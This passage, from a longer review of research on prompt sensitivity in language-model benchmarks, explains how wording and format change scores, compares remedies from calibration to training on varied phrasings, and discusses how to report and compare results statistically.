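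This framework separates two effects that the brittleness score combines. A prompt effect makes all items easier or harder by the same amount. An item-by-prompt interaction occurs when a wording makes some items easier and others harder. Messing also includes effects of temperature, the model or judge, and several other interactions.

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from what each percentage is a share of. *Brittlebench* divides the variance of single answers, while Messing divides the variance of the average score over the whole test. For one model at one temperature, with N items, V prompts and R repetitions, the main terms of that variance are

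item / N + prompt / V + interaction / (N × V) + rerun / (N × V × R).

The interaction can be large in single answers and still almost vanish from the average, because its flips cancel out over many items and prompts. A prompt effect shrinks only if the tester adds prompts. Take an invented model with no rerun variation, tested on 1,000 items:

| Source | Variance | Share in single answers | Share in the average, 1 prompt | Share in the average, 16 prompts |
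|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.125 | 50% | 36% | 90% |
| Interaction | 0.125 | 50% | 36% | 6% |
| Prompt | 0.0001 | 0.04% | 29% | 4% |

Every column describes the same model. Its brittleness score is about 50%, but with 16 prompts the two prompt terms make up only 10% of the variance in its average score. The prompt effect has a standard deviation of one percentage point, which is too small to notice in single answers, but it contributes more than a quarter of the uncertainty in a test with one prompt.

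In Messing's analysis of AILuminate, a safety benchmark scored by LLM judges, variation between reruns is large for individual items but contributes less than 0.5% of the variance in the average score. The choice of judge contributes 43.8%, and disagreement between judges about particular items contributes another 16.7%. MMLU has no variance from judges because its answers are marked against a key.

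The percentages change again when we compare two models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently. Wang counts prompt formatting as one possible source of prediction noise. Two models that take the same test tend to do worse on the same questions, so much of the data noise cancels out of the difference between their scores. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. Since variance is the square of the standard error, the questions typically account for less than a fifth of the variance in the difference, even though they may account for most of the variance in each model's own score.

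The choice of prompts matters as much as the formula. *Brittlebench* deliberately includes damaged prompts and notes in its appendix that harsher changes would raise the scores. Messing allows only wordings that keep the task and answer format the same, and so excluded a fifth wording that lacked the instruction to answer with a letter. Many replies to that wording were cut off before they reached an answer. Including it and counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt share on MMLU from 2.7% to 70%.

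## Can a model be trained to answer the same way in every format?

Training can make a model more consistent on the tasks and phrasings in its training data, but much of that gain usually disappears on new ones. Other remedies correct the model's outputs or combine several outputs, without retraining it. Which remedy is likely to work depends partly on how a small change in the prompt alters the answer.

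### From the prompt to the answer

A language model processes a prompt in layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers, and the model computes the probabilities of the next token from the last token's final hidden state. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat everything after a given layer as a mathematical function of the hidden state at that layer. Suppose two prompts with the same meaning have hidden states h₀ and h₁. If these are close together, the log-probability of a token y changes by roughly

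log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀),

where g is the gradient, which describes how the log-probability responds to a small change in each number of the hidden state. The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so to this approximation

|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product of the distance and the gradient still rose. An image classifier, by contrast, moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to prompts because they spread equivalent prompts apart.

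The bound alone doesn't establish this. With a gradient of length 0.05 and a distance of 70, the log-probability could change by up to 3.5, which would make the token 33 times as likely. But if the difference between the hidden states is at right angles to the gradient, the probability hardly changes. The true change in the output is also the same whichever layer the bound is calculated for, so a bound that rises through the layers is only getting looser. The comparison with the classifier is also uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1 but apparently used unscaled distances for the language models, whose hidden states tend to get longer from layer to layer.

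Their steering experiment is better evidence. They ran two equivalent prompts, replaced the first prompt's hidden state at one layer with the second's, and let the model finish. This sets the distance at that layer to zero. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the average difference in the log-probability of the correct answer was:

| No replacement | A quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters |
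|---|---|---|---|
| 2.49 | 1.66 | 1.06 | 0.73 |

A difference of 2.49 means the correct letter is about 12 times as probable under one prompt as under the other, and a difference of 0.73 means it is about twice as probable. The difference shrank in all 11 models and on all four multiple-choice benchmarks, so the effect of the wording passes through these hidden states.

The method itself causes part of the reduction, though. Copying the hidden states of every token would make the two outputs identical in any model, and copying at a later layer leaves fewer layers in which the rest of the prompt can affect the output. Steering is also not much use as a remedy, because it requires running the second prompt and doesn't show which of the two answers is right.

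The templates may also exaggerate the problem. Some of the 12 end with "Answer:" and others stop after the last option, so a letter is a much more natural next token after some than after others. This could explain why, in most of the models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked at how the words of a question combine to produce the answer. For two words, such as "green" and "hand" in "He is a green hand" (an idiom for a beginner), the interaction is

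I = v(both) − v("green" only) − v("hand" only) + v(neither).

Here v is the log-odds of the correct answer when a mask token replaces all the other words. A similar formula covers larger groups of words, and the interactions of all groups add up exactly to the model's output.

One study tested 50 open models with templates that differed in details such as casing and separators. When a new template changed the answer, about half of the strong interactions changed sign. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the strong interactions changed sign, more than doubled or shrank to less than half. A model can therefore reach the same answer through a rather different calculation. It is less clear how much this matters, because many combinations of interaction values have the same sum, and the study measures interactions using sentences full of mask tokens, which are unlike anything a user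 would write. Its measure for ranking models is also severe, giving an interaction that goes from 0.52 to −0.06 the same maximum score as one that goes from 0.52 to −0.52.

Interactions were more stable in larger models, in models after fine-tuning, and when the prompt contained solved examples. They were less stable in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. The improvements were mostly in interactions among a few words, while those among many words remained unstable. Qin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that complex patterns are harder for models to stabilise. The arithmetic may add to the instability, because an interaction among eight words is computed by adding and subtracting 256 model outputs, and small changes in each can accumulate.

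### Correcting the output or combining several prompts

The easiest remedies don't change the model. Unified Instruction Tuning can rewrite a test prompt in a style used in the model's training. A tester can also ask for reasoning before the answer, though this second step hardly reduced sensitivity in *Brittlebench*. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared several other methods on eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters. It used 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, ten formats of the kind that FormatSpread generates, and two solved examples in each prompt.

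Batch Calibration corrects for a format that pushes the model towards a particular answer. It takes the log-probability of each answer and subtracts that answer's average over a batch of items:

score(y) = log P(y | x) − average of log P(y | x′) over all items x′ in the batch.

Suppose a format makes a model favour "yes", so that "yes" has an average log-probability of −0.4 and "no" has −1.2. On one item, "yes" has −0.6 and "no" has −0.8, so the model would answer "yes". Subtracting each answer's average gives −0.2 for "yes" and +0.4 for "no", which changes the answer to "no".

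Template Ensembles run the same item in several formats and average the probabilities. The third method in the table instead fine-tunes the model on examples in many formats. It uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

| Method | Accuracy compared with ordinary few-shot prompts | Models with a significantly smaller spread | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
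| Batch Calibration | higher for all eight models | 6 of 8 | almost none |
| Template Ensembles | lower | 4 of 8 | one run per format |
| LoRA with varied formats | much higher | 1 of 8 | labelled data and training |

Ensembles lost accuracy because a single bad format could distort the average. Sensitivity-aware decoding penalises answers whose probability changes when random tokens in the prompt are replaced. It ranked last for classification performance.

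Batch Calibration did well only when the correct answers were fairly evenly distributed. Seleznyov and colleagues resampled the tasks so that one answer was correct for 90% of the items, and scored the methods with the Matthews correlation, which gives no credit for always choosing the most common answer. Batch Calibration's average rank among the five methods, including ordinary few-shot prompts, worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, while the ordinary prompts improved from 2.9 to 2.7. The example above shows why. If "yes" has a high average because it is usually correct, subtracting that average turns right answers into wrong ones. The method therefore suits a benchmark with balanced answers better than real cases, where nobody knows the proportions in advance.

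The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, two large models from 2025, on ten of the tasks. Providers don't always reveal probabilities, so they replaced averaging with a majority vote over the answers from different formats:

| Model | Accuracy, single format | Spread, single format | Accuracy, majority vote | Spread, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 points | 62.5% | 1.8 points |
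| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 points | 74.2% | 2.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.3% | 16.1 points | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5% | 19.0 points | | |

Voting did not reduce accuracy, because the other formats outnumber a single bad one, but each answer takes several runs. Voting also needs no training data, so it is no harder to use on new tasks. The two large models' scores varied little across formats on average, and some of that variation was probably chance, but their spreads reached 8 to 10 points on individual tasks.

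The scoring method made a larger difference than most of the remedies. For Gemma-2-9B, the standard deviation across formats was about 16 points when the generated answer had to match the reference exactly, but 1.5 points when the scorer compared the probabilities of the options. For this reason, Seleznyov and colleagues recommend comparing probabilities. Hua and colleagues had found that scoring by probabilities was less stable, but they compared it with an LLM judge rather than with exact matching, and their multiple-choice prompts varied the form of the answer.

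### Training on many phrasings

Fine-tuning on varied formats hardly reduced the spread, perhaps because the models had already gone through instruction tuning and had less to learn from the extra training than a base model would. The gain in accuracy depended on the training data. When Seleznyov and colleagues trained on a general instruction dataset instead of data from the test tasks, accuracy fell below that of the model with ordinary few-shot prompts and no extra training. Results changed little when the test formats combined features from the training formats in new ways, but fine-tuning had barely improved robustness in the first place.

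In a larger experiment, reported in the University of Potsdam master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) trained four base models on 48 datasets, each with several templates written by people. Sadrieh trained all the parameters of the two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, and used LoRA for the two models with 8 billion parameters. The tests covered new items from the training tasks and 11 datasets from task types absent from the training data, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

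The main score is ROUGE-L on the model's written answer. The measure of steadiness is the variance within items, as in the brittleness score, averaged over all items that the model solves with at least one template. The next table shows what changed when training used a random mixture of phrasings instead of one template per dataset:

| Model | Score, familiar tasks | Variance, familiar tasks | Score, new tasks | Variance, new tasks |
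|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +12.4 | −58% | +4.1 | −23% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | +7.6 | −52% | +2.6 | −7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +7.5 | −75% | +2.0 | −14% |
| Qwen3-8B | +2.3 | −28% | +1.4 | +1% |

Mixing phrasings therefore improved accuracy, and part of that improvement carried over to new tasks, but most of the reduction in variance did not. On familiar tasks, the model trained on mixed phrasings had an obvious advantage because its training data included the test templates. On new tasks, both models faced new templates, and the difference in variance was small. The mixed-phrasing model also trained for several times as many steps, although Sadrieh reports that longer training brought no benefit in early trials.

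Training on several templates worked better than choosing one good template. Llama-3.2-1B scored 52.2 on new tasks when trained on the mixture, 49.4 when trained on templates chosen at random, and 44.9 when trained on the template that had looked best for each dataset. The two small models had the same best template in only about 30% of datasets.

### Penalising disagreement and aligning representations

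Some methods add a direct incentive for consistency. The next table compares three of them with the plain mixture on the new tasks. Each cell gives the average score, then the variance within items:

| Training method | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed phrasings | 52.2 / 0.114 | 54.8 / 0.124 | 65.8 / 0.031 | 59.9 / 0.033 |
| Penalty for disagreement | 52.1 / 0.124 | 51.1 / 0.143 | 65.5 / 0.022 | 56.9 / 0.036 |
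| Aligned representations | 51.0 / 0.119 | 54.5 / 0.130 | 64.3 / 0.035 | 59.4 / 0.030 |
| Merged updates | 50.0 / 0.067 | 54.1 / 0.056 | 64.3 / 0.026 | 55.0 / 0.034 |

The penalty for disagreement comes from a method called prompt perturbation consistency learning. Let P and Q be the model's output distributions under two phrasings of the same item, and M = (P + Q) / 2 their midpoint. The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

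JS = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Training minimises the usual error plus a multiple of this penalty.

On familiar tasks, the penalty made the Llama models more consistent across phrasings. For Llama-3.2-1B, the divergence between phrasings was 0.024, compared with 0.032 for the plain mixture. On new tasks, the divergence was 0.088, slightly more than the mixture's 0.084. The larger Llama model became more consistent on new tasks and lost only 0.3 points of accuracy, but Qwen3-0.6B became less consistent and lost 3.7 points. Sadrieh tuned the weight of the penalty on only one small model, so better tuning might help. When Seleznyov and colleagues tested a penalty of this kind, it gave lower accuracy and a larger spread than fine-tuning on varied formats alone.

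Contrastive instruction tuning instead targets the hidden states, rewarding the model when two phrasings of the same item have similar hidden states and items with different answers have dissimilar ones. To see whether this worked, Sadrieh subtracted the average similarity between different items from the average similarity between phrasings of one item. For Llama-3.2-1B, the difference was 0.78 at the end of the correct answer, where the training had applied the reward, but only 0.21 at the end of the prompt, slightly below the plain mixture's 0.24. The model learned to group phrasings together only once it had seen the answer, so the grouping could not help it choose one.

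In the thesis's next experiment, applying the reward at the end of the prompt raised the figure there to 0.61 in both small models but did not make their answers more consistent. The score barely changed for Llama-3.2-1B and fell by 4.4 points for Qwen3-0.6B.

This result counts against a simple reading of Liu and Chu's explanation. If the distance between hidden states were the main cause of inconsistent answers, moving equivalent prompts closer together should have made the answers more consistent. The test is inexact because the similarity measure ignores the length of the vectors and training can also change other parts of the model. Still, the result suggests that the direction of the remaining difference matters more than its size, as the formula with the gradient also implies.

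### Merging conflicting updates

Sadrieh's own method starts from the observation that few templates are good or bad for every item. For each item, take the score with its best template minus the score with its worst, and average these gaps over the dataset. Then take the average score of the best template overall minus that of the worst. If the same templates are best and worst for every item, the two numbers are equal. The thesis defines the interaction share as

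1 − (gap between template averages) / (average gap within items).

The four-item example used above for the brittleness score shows the difference. Two of the items flipped, so the average gap within items was 0.5. In the first version, all three formats scored 50%, so the interaction share is 100%. In the second version, the formats scored 75%, 75% and 25%, so the interaction share is 0%, although the brittleness score was almost the same.

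Across the four models and 11 test datasets, the interaction share averaged 54%. It was above 70% on ANLI and WiC (which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences), but only 15% on HellaSwag, where some templates worked badly for nearly all items. A high share doesn't always mean that items and templates interact meaningfully, because a model that guessed at random would also have a share near 100%. Some of the highest shares came from the smallest model on hard tasks, such as 93% for Qwen3-0.6B on WiC.

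During training, each phrasing of an item produces its own gradient, which specifies a change to every parameter. For 57% of the parameters in Llama-3.2-1B, at least two phrasings produced changes in opposite directions. With five phrasings and random directions, the figure would be 94% (1 − 2 × 0.5⁵), so the phrasings agree much more than they would by chance. Ordinary training averages the gradients, and the conflicts make the average about a fifth smaller than a typical single gradient.

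Prompt-TIES, the better of the thesis's two methods for accuracy, replaces this average with a merge in three steps. It first sets the smallest 20% of the changes suggested by each phrasing to zero. For each parameter, it then adds up what is left and keeps the sign of the total. Finally, it averages only the suggestions with that sign. For one parameter and four phrasings, this could look as follows:

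| | Phrasing 1 | Phrasing 2 | Phrasing 3 | Phrasing 4 | Average used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | +0.60 | +0.40 | −0.30 | +0.01 | +0.18 |
| After removing small values | +0.60 | +0.40 | −0.30 | 0 | |
| After choosing the positive sign | +0.60 | +0.40 | left out | left out | +0.50 |

The second method, Prompt-DARE, removes 20% of the values at random, enlarges the rest to compensate, and then chooses signs in the same way.

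The fairest baseline for Prompt-TIES is training that puts the same phrasings in each batch but averages them normally. Compared with this, Prompt-TIES reduced the variance within items by 44% for Llama-3.2-1B and 50% for Qwen3-0.6B, but lowered the average score by 0.4 and 0.6 points. This reduction in variance carried over to new tasks with new templates, while most of the other gains had not. Compared with training on the random mixture of phrasings, the average score was 2.2 and 0.7 points lower.

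Even after merging, a benchmark score for Llama-3.2-1B would still depend heavily on the template. The gap between its best and worst templates was 29 points, compared with 31 for the random mixture. Most of the improvement also disappears when the score is based on which option the model finds most likely. Scored that way, the variance in Llama-3.2-1B was 0.151 with merging and 0.165 with the mixture, and in Qwen3-0.6B it was 0.063 and 0.064. Merging seems to have made what the models write more consistent, with much less effect on which option they prefer.

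Merging also didn't help much in the larger models. The variance fell slightly in Llama-3.1-8B and not at all in Qwen3-8B, which scored 4.9 points lower than it did with the mixture. Sadrieh suspects that LoRA is responsible, because its added parameters don't line up in a way that makes merging them one by one meaningful. But only the two large models used LoRA, so their size could also explain the result. Merging also needs more memory, since it stores a separate gradient for each phrasing.

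### Practising several types of question

All of these methods keep the type of question the same, but Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) varied it in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*. They took 11,842 multiple-choice items from six benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, and had language models rewrite each one as a true-or-false statement, a sentence with a blank and an open question. Each item had three wordings in each type, and a model had to get at least two right to be credited with solving the item in that type.

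They then fine-tuned GLM4-9B on different versions of the training items. The version with 30% of the items in all four types had about as many training examples as the multiple-choice version, while the full version had roughly twice as many:

| Training | Solved in at least one type | Solved in all four | Solved in all four, among items solved as fill-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 12.1% | 49% |
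| Multiple choice only | 81.6% | 12.1% | 53% |
| 30% of items in all types, chosen at random | 90.4% | 17.0% | 61% |
| 30% of items in all types, chosen for inconsistency | 90.2% | 17.8% | 62% |
| All items in all types | 92.2% | 19.6% | 60% |

Liu and colleagues measure robustness by dividing the third column by the second, which gives 16% before training and 21% after full training. This understates the model's consistency, because a model that guessed would get at least two of three true-or-false statements right half the time, and each of those items would count as solved in one question type. The last column, calculated from their figures, avoids most of this problem because it is hard to fill in a blank correctly by guessing.

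Training on several types made the model more consistent by either measure. Accuracy also rose, by 5 points on multiple choice, 15 on true-or-false statements and about 8 on each of the other two. Training on multiple choice alone raised multiple-choice accuracy slightly more but left the share solved in all four types unchanged, so the gain in consistency didn't come just from more training. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with the share solved in all four types rising from 6.7% to 13.4% after training on several types and to 6.8% after training on multiple choice alone.

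No model could be expected to reach 100%, because human annotators judged that only about 92% of the rewritten questions kept the original answer. Model size helped at least as much as training. Without extra training, GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of the items in all four types, more than the 9-billion-parameter model did after full training. Training raised GLM4-32B's score to 31.1%.

The benefit was much smaller outside the six benchmarks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, full training raised GLM4-9B's accuracy by 0.9 points on multiple-choice questions, 0.1 on true-or-false questions and 1.2 on open questions. The two training versions that used 30% of the items lowered true-or-false accuracy by about 1.5 points. BIG-Bench Hard doesn't present the same item as several question types, so these results can't show whether the gain in consistency carried over. The full training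 also included every question type used in the tests, so they can't show whether training on these four types would make a model more consistent on a fifth.

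## How should benchmark results be reported and compared?

None of these training methods makes a model's score independent of the prompt, so testers still have to decide which prompts to use and how to summarise the results. They can give every model the same format, run every model in a sample of formats and report the distribution of scores, or search for the format that suits each model best. The choice can change the winner, as in this invented example of two models that answer the same 2,500 items in six formats:

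| Format | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 80.0% | +2.0 |
| 2 | 79.2% | 80.6% | −1.4 |
| 3 | 81.0% | 80.4% | +0.6 |
| 4 | 78.4% | 80.6% | −2.2 |
| 5 | 81.4% | 80.4% | +1.0 |
| 6 | 80.0% | 80.6% | −0.6 |
| Average | 80.3% | 80.4% | −0.1 |

Model A scores 2 points higher than model B with format 1 alone, but the two are nearly equal over all six formats together. A leads 82.0% to 80.6% when each model gets its best format, but B leads 80.0% to 78.4% when each gets its worst, because the format hardly affects B's score.

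### What each policy measures

| Policy | What the score estimates | Whom it favours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed format | Performance with that exact prompt | Models that have practised similar prompts | One run per model |
| A sample of formats | Typical performance and how much it varies | Models that do fairly well with any prompt | One run per format, or fewer with statistical estimation |
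| Each model's best format | Performance after someone has tuned the prompt | Models with one very good format, and testers who try many prompts | A search for every model, and new items to check the result |

A fixed format is easy for others to repeat, and it is the right choice for a company that has already settled on a prompt. It is less suitable for general comparisons because the best format differs from model to model. Gu and colleagues use a limited version of the best-format policy, keeping the higher of a model's letter and cloze scores.

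*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of government evaluators, recommends always scoring every model's answers by the same criteria. It allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that works badly with a model reveals little about its ability. It advises testers who adjust their prompts along the way to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

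### Thousands of rewordings

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) argued for testing models with many prompts in *State of What Art?*. For each of 25 tasks, they had GPT-3.5 write about 200 versions of the instruction and removed by hand those that no longer fitted the task. Ten of the tasks came from LMentry, a set of simple word puzzles, and 15 from BIG-Bench Hard. They tested up to 16 open models on 100 items per task with every version. They also used 14 tasks with instructions that people had written for Sun and colleagues' experiment, and ran a smaller test on four OpenAI models. The study covers 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million answers.

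Mizrahi and colleagues used Kendall's W to measure how similarly the instructions ranked the models. W is 1 if every instruction gives the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. With this many instructions, it almost equals the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two instructions. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMentry tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-Bench Hard. The BIG-Bench Hard prompts included an example of the required answer format, which may partly explain the higher agreement.

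The most striking reversals in model rankings are less informative. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first with one instruction and ninth with another, but the researchers had picked the two instructions whose rankings differed most. With 175 instructions there are about 15,000 pairs, and some would produce very different rankings by chance when each score comes from 100 items.

Scoring probably adds to the differences too. When the instruction changed from "the word that rhymes" to "a word that rhymes", the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, rose from 3% to 78%. The model only had to choose between two words, so guessing would have given about 50%, and a score of 3% suggests that most replies took a form the scoring program did not accept. The BIG-bench tasks required replies to match the reference exactly, the kind of rigid rule that Hua and colleagues criticise.

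### Best, average or worst?

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary score depends on who will use it. Someone building a single application, such as a program that classifies news, can choose one instruction and keep it, so they need the model's score with its best instruction. A developer presenting a new model should report the average over instructions, because the model's users will phrase their requests in many ways.

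For a chatbot or a platform with many tasks, they propose a score that combines the two:

combined score = best × (1 − (best − average)).

On the rhyming task, Falcon-7B reached 74% with its best instruction but averaged 17% across instructions, a gap of 57 points. Its combined score is therefore 0.74 × (1 − 0.57) = 0.32. A model that scored 60% with every instruction would get 0.60 and rank well above Falcon-7B, even though Falcon-7B's best score is higher.

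They do not define a worst-case score, which matters most to people who cannot tune their prompts. The lowest observed score is a poor choice because, like the spread, it depends on how many prompts the tester tries. The paper introducing PromptEval, a method described below, suggests the 5% quantile, the score that a model exceeds with about 95% of the prompts.

Scores from the original benchmark instructions were a poor substitute for any of these summaries. On most tasks, the top three models with the original instruction were not the top three by average or best score. The OpenAI models scored above their estimated average with the original instruction in 72.5% of cases. Testers don't need to check every rewording by hand, because on all but one task, removing the faulty ones (10% to 16% of the total) hardly changed how the models ranked on these summaries.

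*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes similar summaries for individual questions, using a model's strict, expected and "any" accuracy over rewordings. A question that the model answers correctly in nine of ten wordings counts as 0 toward strict accuracy, 0.9 toward expected accuracy and 1 toward "any" accuracy. Reports must also give the number of wordings, because it affects the results. If a model had an independent 95% chance of answering each wording correctly, its strict accuracy would be about 90% with two wordings but only 60% with ten.

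### Estimating the distribution from a few runs

Running 100 formats on every item takes 100 times as much compute as running one. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval to reduce this computation. PromptEval estimates the whole distribution of scores across formats from a small share of the possible format-item combinations, whereas FormatSpread searches for the best and worst formats.

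Suppose there are 100 templates and 250 questions, or 25,000 combinations. Two ordinary runs use enough compute to test 500 of them. PromptEval spreads these evenly, so that each template gets five questions and each question appears in two templates. Averaging the five results for each template would be almost useless, because at a true accuracy of 60% the standard error would be 22 percentage points, and equally good templates would seem to differ widely.

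PromptEval therefore fits a model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the template and on the difficulty of the question:

P(correct with template i on question j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ)).

A better template has a higher θ, and a harder question has a higher β. With θ = 1, the chance of a correct answer is 73% on a question with β = 0 and 27% on one with β = 2. The estimate can therefore account for a template that happened to be tested on five hard questions. In more complex versions, θ also depends on features of the template, such as its punctuation or a numerical summary of its text, so results from one template help to estimate θ for similar ones.

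The program then fills in the missing results. If a template got four of its five questions right and the fitted equation predicts an average of 62% on the other 245, its estimated score is

(4 + 0.62 × 245) / 250 = 62.4%.

Sorting the 100 estimates gives the median, the 5% quantile and any other quantile.

On MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and LMentry, these estimates were much closer to the true distribution than simple averages from the same data. The estimated median was usually accurate after 200 evaluations per task, but the extreme quantiles needed more. Maia Polo and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure takes as much computation as two to four ordinary runs.

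The basic equation assumes that a good template helps on every question. It therefore misses cases where changing the template corrects some answers and makes others wrong, so its estimate of a template's score is more reliable than its predictions for single questions. The distribution also covers only the templates that the tester supplied, and the method gives no guidance on which to include.

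Maia Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on all of MMLU with 100 templates. When scores were averaged over the 57 subjects, the spreads were fairly small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within individual subjects, the typical spread was around 10 points, but random disagreement between templates could account for much of that. In a subject with 100 questions, if any two templates disagreed at random on 8% of them, the best and worst of 100 equally good templates would still differ by about 10 points. Rankings by subject therefore warrant more caution than rankings on the whole benchmark.

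### Accuracy over natural variants

In *Position* (2026, first released in September 2025), Jo and Wilson argue that a benchmark score is an estimate of ability and that testers should state the assumptions behind that estimate. To show how much wording affects scores, they asked each question in 20 of the variants that Mizrahi and colleagues had collected and compared the average score with the score from the original wording. They tested seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on eight tasks from LMentry and BIG-Bench Hard.

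The two estimates differed by up to 15 points, in either direction. On the rhyming task, Llama-3.2-3B scored lower with the original wording than its average over the variants, and Qwen2.5-7B scored higher. On a task about cause and intention, smaller Qwen and Gemma models scored higher than larger ones from the same families with the original wording, but lower when scores were averaged over the variants. Jo and Wilson also shuffled the order of the options, which may account for some of these changes.

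They also report that correctness on a single question typically varied by 10 to 50 points across wordings. This is weaker evidence, because the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.9 and apparently answered each wording only once. A question that a model gets right half the time would vary by 50 points on their measure even if the wording had no effect. In a smaller test, the scores of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini shifted by up to about 8 points on a movie task and somewhat more on GPQA.

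Averaging results across variants of a question recovers a model's true accuracy only if the variants are a representative sample of how people would ask it. Jo and Wilson prove that otherwise the average converges to the true accuracy plus a constant bias, no matter how many variants the tester adds. For example, if one language model with a formal style writes all 20 variants, the average measures performance on formally worded questions.

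### The best prompt changes with the sample

The best-format policy assumes that a tester can find the best format. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tested this by ranking 20 prompts for each of three small models, Mistral-7B, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B. They repeated the ranking on five random samples of questions from GSM8K and MMLU, always giving every prompt the same questions. These are the results with 200 questions per sample:

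| Model | Benchmark | Average rank correlation between samples | Pairs of samples with the same best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | GSM8K | 0.88 | 20% |
| Mistral | MMLU | 0.60 | 0% |
| Phi | GSM8K | 0.91 | 20% |
| Phi | MMLU | 0.82 | 30% |
| Qwen | GSM8K | 0.67 | 30% |
| Qwen | MMLU | 0.86 | 10% |

The same prompts usually did badly across samples, but the best prompt was seldom the same. For Mistral on MMLU, a different prompt came first in each of the five samples. Du and colleagues describe rankings on MMLU as more stable than on GSM8K, but their figures show this only for Qwen.

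One proposal is to choose the prompt with the highest average after subtracting a penalty for variable results. This did better than choosing by the average alone in six of 18 settings, worse in four and the same in eight, so it makes little difference overall.

If the leading prompts are nearly equal, picking the wrong one matters little. The larger risk is that the winner's score is too high, because the tester chose it for a high score that was partly luck. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good, and any two of them give different results at random on 20% of 200 questions. The winner would then score about 4 points above its true accuracy. A tester who tried 20 prompts for one model and only two for its rival would give the first model an unfair advantage. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise testing the chosen prompt again on new questions.

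### When a 2-point lead depends on the format

Suppose a tester had run only format 1 in the table at the start of this section. Of the 2,500 items, A alone gets 150 right and B alone gets 100, so A leads by 50 items, or 2 points. McNemar's test gives

(150 − 100)² / (150 + 100) = 10,

a result that chance alone would produce about twice in a thousand tests. The 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points. That is a sound conclusion about format 1, and A would probably also lead on new items in the same format.

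It does not show that A is better in general. The six differences average −0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1.6, so the standard error of the average is 1.6 / √6 = 0.64. With only six formats, the 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors on each side, from −1.8 to +1.6 points, so the tester cannot say which model is better on these items across formats of this kind. Taking the difference within each format matters because a format that lowers both models' scores by 5 points then has no effect on the comparison.

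More items would not have solved the problem. The lead measured in one format is the sum of three terms:

measured lead = average lead over formats + effect of this format on the lead + item error.

Only the last term shrinks when the tester adds items. If the format favours A, it does so on the new items too. Suppose the effect of the format has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the item error is 0.63 points with 2,500 items. The standard error of the lead is then:

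| Items | One format | Six formats |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1.63 points | 0.88 points |
| 10,000 | 1.53 points | 0.69 points |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 points | 0.61 points |

The last column is based on the conservative assumption that adding formats does not reduce the item error. Even so, 2,500 items in six formats give a more accurate comparison than a million items in one format.

Varying the wording from item to item within a benchmark helps less than it might seem. Jo and Wilson point out that the same people or program usually produce all the questions, so the questions share a style, and any advantage that style gives one model affects many items at once.

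### Safety thresholds that depend on one prompt

Some safety tests lead to a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a model gives harmful answers too often to release. If the result is near the threshold, the choice of prompt can change the decision. However, the evidence on prompt formats comes mainly from tests of ability, according to *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban's (2026) survey of 373 studies of evaluation and safety. For safety tests, they call sensitivity to prompt format "a testable concern rather than a demonstrated effect".

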